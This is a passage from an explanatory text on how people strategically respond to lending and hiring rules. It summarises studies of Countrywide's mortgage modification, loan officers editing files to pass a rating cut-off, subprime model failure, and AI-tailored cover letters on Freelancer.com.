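where $\beta_t$ contains the program's weights in round $t$, $b_t$ contains the weights that applicants believe in, and $\kappa$ is the speed at which they learn. If $\kappa$ is 0, the employer has only the one-time change to deal with. If it is 1, applicants are always just one round behind the program. At 0.1, beliefs cover a tenth of the distance to a new rule in the first round and about 65% after ten, so one hiring round would be too short a trial.

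The experiments provide a starting value for $b$, at least for how people weigh analysis against intuition, but they don't estimate $\kappa$. To measure $\kappa$, an employer could randomly assign groups of applicants to AI assessors with different rules, let each group see some past results, and repeat this over several rounds. The groups' applications would drift apart if people were learning the rules, but stay alike if they were only reacting to AI in general.

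The employer should record what each applicant knew about the assessor. The same self-description may come from a naturally analytical person who expected a human, or from a less analytical one who expected an AI. If the training data include both kinds of applicant without recording which assessor they expected, that expectation becomes a hidden cause of the self-descriptions the program receives.

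## Observations of lending and hiring markets

In Kenya, the researchers decided who faced which rule in which week. In a real market, a bank or an employer changes its rule for a reason, and that reason may also affect how people behave. A bank that tightens its standards in a recession will probably see more defaults whether or not anyone responds to the new standards. Researchers who study real markets therefore look for a change that affected some people and not others.

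A common method is *difference-in-differences*. Suppose missed payments rise from 5% to 6.5% at a lender that changed its rule, and from 5% to 6% at similar lenders that did not. The method attributes one percentage point of the rise to the economy and the remaining half point to the rule. This assumes that without the new rule, missed payments would have risen by the same amount at all of these lenders.

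### Borrowers who fell behind to get help

To settle lawsuits brought by several US states, the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial Corporation agreed to offer easier terms to borrowers who were seriously behind on their payments. The rule involved no scoring model, but it gave Countrywide's other borrowers a reason to miss payments they could afford.

*Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior* (Mayer, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) used difference-in-differences to measure the response. Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by more than 0.54 percentage points immediately after the announcement, a relative increase of 10%. An earlier version (Mayer, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reported a relative increase of 13%.

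Two findings count against the possibility that Countrywide's customers were simply in more financial trouble than the control group. The increase in defaults was largest among borrowers who seemed least likely to default otherwise, including people with plenty of unused credit on their cards. Hardship would normally affect the weakest borrowers first. Econlib's *Incentives Matter* also quotes the researchers' finding that the settlement had no effect on defaults on credit cards and second mortgages, which it didn't cover. Someone who had lost a job would probably fall behind on those too.

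A change in who applied for loans is unlikely to explain the result, because the borrowers already had their mortgages when they heard the news. The study is therefore unusually strong evidence that borrowers respond to a policy before the lender takes any action on their accounts.

Borrowers' strategic response could also mislead a program that learns whom to help. Suppose 40 out of every 100 delinquent borrowers used to recover after getting easier terms. If ten more people fall behind on purpose to get those terms, and all of them then resume paying, the recovery rate rises from 40% to about 45%. The program appears to work better, although the lender has given up money to ten people who would have paid in full.

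### Loan officers who changed the file

A bank can keep loan officers' private judgement out of its decisions by basing each one solely on a score, but officers may still control what goes into the score.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Each application received a statistical rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), based on an outside credit score and data such as age, income, expenses and debts. The bank automatically rejected applicants rated worse than a cut-off. Loan officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the data and request a new rating. Their bonuses depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid.

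In one case, an officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one grade too poor for a loan. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, but the application failed again. The officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

On 1 January 2009 the bank moved its cut-off rating from 14 to 11. Before the change, officers rated an application an average of 2.09 times if its first rating was 14, which just passed, and 3.23 times if it was 15, which failed. After the change, the average was 1.93 times for a first rating of 11 and 2.76 for a 12. With controls for the customer, the loan and the officer, a failing first rating led to about 30% more ratings.

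After the bank tightened its standards, the number of attempts rose for applications with a first rating of 12 to 14, which had just become unacceptable. It barely changed for those rated 11 or better, and mostly fell for those rated 15 or worse, which were now further from the cut-off. The recession is an obvious alternative explanation, since the bank tightened its standards because it was worried about the economy, but a recession would be unlikely to increase attempts at only those three ratings.

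Officers who rated an application again might also have been correcting honest mistakes. To test this, Berg and colleagues compared how many borrowers defaulted within a year of getting their loans.

| Period | Default rate at the cut-off, one or two attempts | Default rate at the cut-off, more than two attempts | Gap at the cut-off | Gap two grades better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 14 | 7.1% | 12.2% | 5.1 points | 0.5 points |
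| Cut-off at 11 | 7.8% | 10.1% | 2.3 points | −0.2 points |

Repeated rating attempts were associated with more defaults at the cut-off, where a small change to the data could turn a refusal into a loan. If officers had only been correcting mistakes, borrowers with the same final rating should have defaulted about equally often. Defaults were also more common when officers made their changes quickly, and when they reduced a customer's recorded debts or expenses. Officers could reduce these by leaving something out, but they needed documents to add income.

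*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the final version of the study, reports that manipulation was widespread and that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Loan officers with poor results manipulated more towards the end of the year.

The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier ones because one risk-management system, which most officers didn't know about, had saved them. A program trained on the official records couldn't tell a customer with an unedited 11 from one with an edited 11. The officer's edits would then be a hidden cause, since they affect who gets a loan and indicate who is likely to default. Keeping every version of the file would at least make this cause visible.

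### Lenders who stopped asking questions

Loan officers can make a score less reliable without falsifying anything. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a controlled experiment in which a bank paid some loan officers according to how much they lent. These officers made 31% more loans, and their average loan was 15% larger. The recorded characteristics of approved borrowers didn't change, but the default rate rose by 24%, and the researchers' reconstruction of the bank's default model lost its predictive power.

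Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers overlooked unfavourable *soft information*, which an officer can learn about an applicant but can't easily document. Comparing these officers with others helps rule out the economy as the cause. The comparison is less useful for ruling out a change in who applied, because the bonus encouraged officers to find new customers, who may have been riskier in ways the file didn't show.

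Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that something similar happened across the US market for subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. Selling these loans to investors is called *securitisation*, and the share that lenders sold grew from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer had learned in conversation. A lender that planned to sell a loan therefore had little reason to spend money finding out more.

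A model that predicts default from one lender's records can be wrong for a lender that screens applicants differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty have steady jobs and a 10% chance of default, while the other 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 50% chance. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone and refuses the 20, so 10% of its borrowers default. A lender that sells its loans skips the interviews and accepts everyone, so 18% default. A model fitted to the first lender's records will predict 10% for both lenders.

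The old records are accurate, but they omit the interviews that kept the default rate low. The model attributes the combined effect of the credit score and the interviews to the score alone, so it fails when lenders respond to a market that rewards only the score. Rajan and colleagues connect this to the *Lucas critique*, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that statistical relationships estimated under one policy may not hold when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour.

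To test the idea, they fitted a standard statistical model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted a default rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 13.9%. The average error grew from 7.8 percentage points for 2004 loans to 14.7 for 2005 loans and 25.5 for 2006 loans. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduced the 2005 and 2006 errors to 8.3 and 15.1 points, so retraining helped but didn't stop the error from growing.

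Interest rates also suggest that lenders were using less soft information. Credit score and relative loan size explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Rates for people with the same credit score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where an interview would have been most useful.

### Was it the housing crash?

Falling house prices are the main rival explanation for the mortgage defaults. Rajan and colleagues point out that the model had already failed on loans from 2001 to 2004, even though national house prices did not fall in the two years after those loans were made. When they also gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan, which no forecaster could have known, about half of the prediction error remained.

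They then compared loans with full documentation of income and assets to loans with little or none. Both kinds were common in many of the same areas, so local house prices and unemployment should have affected both. Soft information matters more when there is less documentation, and from 2003 onwards the errors were larger for loans with little or none. In 2001 and 2002 there was no clear difference, although securitisation was already common.

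As a further check, they tested whether a model fitted to earlier low-documentation loans could predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation became so common. Its average error was close to zero, which suggests that the later failure wasn't just the normal result of applying an old model to new loans.

The evidence on lenders is weaker than the evidence on Countrywide's borrowers. Rajan and colleagues didn't know how much each lender securitised, so they relied on a market-wide trend, and anything else that changed steadily over those years could have contributed. Borrowers may also have become more willing to exaggerate their incomes when nobody asked for documents. That would also be a strategic response, but by borrowers rather than lenders, and a lender would need a different remedy. The study provides stronger evidence that the model's inputs lost their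 old meaning than it does about who was responsible.

The version that Rajan, Seru and Vig published in 2015 describes the incentive more broadly. Lenders had reason to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics suggested a worse borrower. The credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's revised its own model in November 2007, after investors had been buying loans without documents for years. The revision raised predicted defaults on those loans by about 60%.

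### When tailored applications became cheap

Language models made it easier for job applicants to respond to employers. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an action that takes time, effort or money can reveal something about a person if it takes less from some people than from others. Suppose a good programmer needs two minutes to write a letter that addresses the details of a job, and a weak one needs ten. If both are willing to spend five minutes for a better chance of getting the job, only the good programmer will write the letter, and employers can use it to tell the two apart. If a language model lets both write it in ten seconds, both will send one, and employers can no longer use it this way.

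Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short jobs. Human employers decide whom to hire, though the site ranks the bids for them, mainly by the worker's reputation and past performance. The study covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored applications from 0 to 18, mostly on how well they addressed the particular job. Cover letters nearly identical to the same worker's others got no credit for tailoring.

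Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher gave an application the same advantage in winning the job as asking for $26 less. By 2024, it was equivalent to asking for $15 less. The letters also became less informative about the work. Before language models spread, each extra point was associated with a chance of completing the job with a five-star rating that was 1.7 percentage points higher, among people who got the job. Afterward, there was no measurable relationship.

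The applicant pool also changed. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the share from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%. Galdin says in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* (Tuck School of Business) that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. An influx of newcomers who write differently could raise the average score even if nobody changed their behaviour.

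To rule this out, Galdin and Silbert compared each worker's letters with that same worker's earlier ones. Average scores still jumped when the site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The change in writing is therefore well established, but the change in what employers value is harder to isolate because the comparison over time also includes any change in the jobs or in what AI can do for a programmer once hired. The star ratings also have the usual selective labels problem.

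### Who had access to the writing tool

The site gave its writing tool only to workers on certain paid plans, which allows a more direct comparison. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job description.

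For the main comparison, Cui and colleagues followed 18,248 workers whose access to the tool didn't depend on changing plans during the study. Access increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Many workers with access didn't use the tool for most of their letters, so the researchers used access as an instrument and estimated that using the tool increased tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written more generic letters gained the most.

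Workers with access were already more active before the tool launched, making about 19 bids per active week compared with two for the others. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the launch, and the more active group might have adopted it faster. Cui and colleagues assume that GPT-4's effect had settled by the time the tool launched. Their estimate for tailoring holds even if the groups' trends diverged somewhat more after the launch than before it.

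The benefit to the workers is much less certain. Access appeared to raise a worker's chance of being contacted by an employer from 7.37% by 0.38 percentage points, but this result could disappear if the two groups' trends differed even slightly. *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise found that language models improved cover letters, particularly those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardised parts of the letter, which had less influence on recruiters.

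### Employers change their rule

Cui and colleagues found that after the tool appeared, the relationship between tailoring and being contacted weakened by 52%, while the relationship between reputation and being contacted strengthened by 22%. Employers thus made much the same correction as the strategy-robust rule in Kenya, but without a formula for manipulation costs.

Recent hiring experience seems to have helped employers adjust. The advantage of a tailored letter fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site shortly before the tool appeared and by 29% among the others. Few employers hire often enough to learn from many past results, so Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced ones were better at noticing that the letters had changed.

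Tailoring lost 70% of its value in letters written with the site's tool and 36% in letters written without it. One explanation for the second drop is that employers couldn't tell which letters came from the tool and became sceptical of all of them. But some of the other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, which neither study could observe. In either case, applicants who tailored their own letters lose out, as honest loan applicants do when a lender raises its cut-off.

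The employers' response affected everyone on the site at the same time, so Cui and colleagues couldn't use workers without the tool as a control group to measure it. Instead, they compared employers' choices before and after the launch. They found that the number of new jobs and purchases of the relevant membership plans stayed stable, and that the decline began within a month of the launch. These findings make a sudden change in the market a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out a change in the kind of work that employers wanted.

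*Signaling in the Age of AI* and *Making Talk Cheap* also overlap, since they use data from the same site and cover the same launch. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate markets would provide. However, Galdin and Silbert compare the market with the period before ChatGPT, while Cui and colleagues' data begin after its release, when letters may already have lost some of their value.

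### How much did the lost signal matter?

Galdin and Silbert built a model to estimate what would happen if letters became useless but nothing else changed. They inferred each worker's ability and costs from bids and the time spent on applications before ChatGPT. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell 5%.

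In the model, able workers lose partly because they tend to need higher pay to take a job. Without a letter to show they are worth it, they have to compete on pay with workers who will accept less. Employers lose little overall, because lower wages roughly offset the drop in ability.

The simulation separates the effect of weaker letters from AI's other possible effects on the job market, which the raw data can't do. But its results depend on the model, particularly on the assumption that more able workers find it easier to put effort into an application. The simulation also removes the signal entirely, whereas employers in 2024 still valued a better letter at $15. The 19% and 14% are therefore estimates for a more extreme case than the one on the site.

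Cui and colleagues found no visible change over about five months in wages or in the share of jobs that led to a hire or a completed project. This doesn't contradict the simulation's main result, because employers could hire just as many people while choosing different ones. Tailoring by itself also explained little of the variation in who got a response, 0.028% before the launch and 0.010% afterwards. Employers on the site could turn to public reviews instead. Newcomers have no reviews, so they may lose more from this shift than established workers, and an employer hiring people for their first job would have less other evidence to use.

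Workers could still improve their chances by editing the letters. More than three-quarters of the letters from the tool went out within a minute of the worker clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance of getting the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Workers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them, so editing may not account for the whole difference.

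### Responses to rules that did not learn by themselves

None of the rules people responded to in these studies came from a reinforcement learner. Countrywide's came from a legal settlement, and the European bank used a fixed statistical rating with a cut-off that its managers chose. Mortgage investors relied on statistical models and reported characteristics, while employers on Freelancer.com made their own judgements. The credit-limit programs and the hiring bandit described earlier did learn, but researchers tested them only on simulators or old records.

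People would have similar reasons to respond to a learned rule. A loan officer with a sales target gains as much from getting a customer past a learned cut-off as past one that a manager chose. The officer might find it harder to discover which entries matter, though the European bank's officers did so by trying different figures until the rating changed. A learner that allowed unlimited attempts would let officers do the same.

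People's responses to a learning program would be harder to measure. The bank moved its cut-off on a single day, and Countrywide's settlement was announced on a clear date, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after. A program that retrains every week makes many small changes, often because customers or the economy have already changed. To separate the policy's effect from those other changes, a lender would need to save each version of its policy and keep some randomly chosen branches on an older one.
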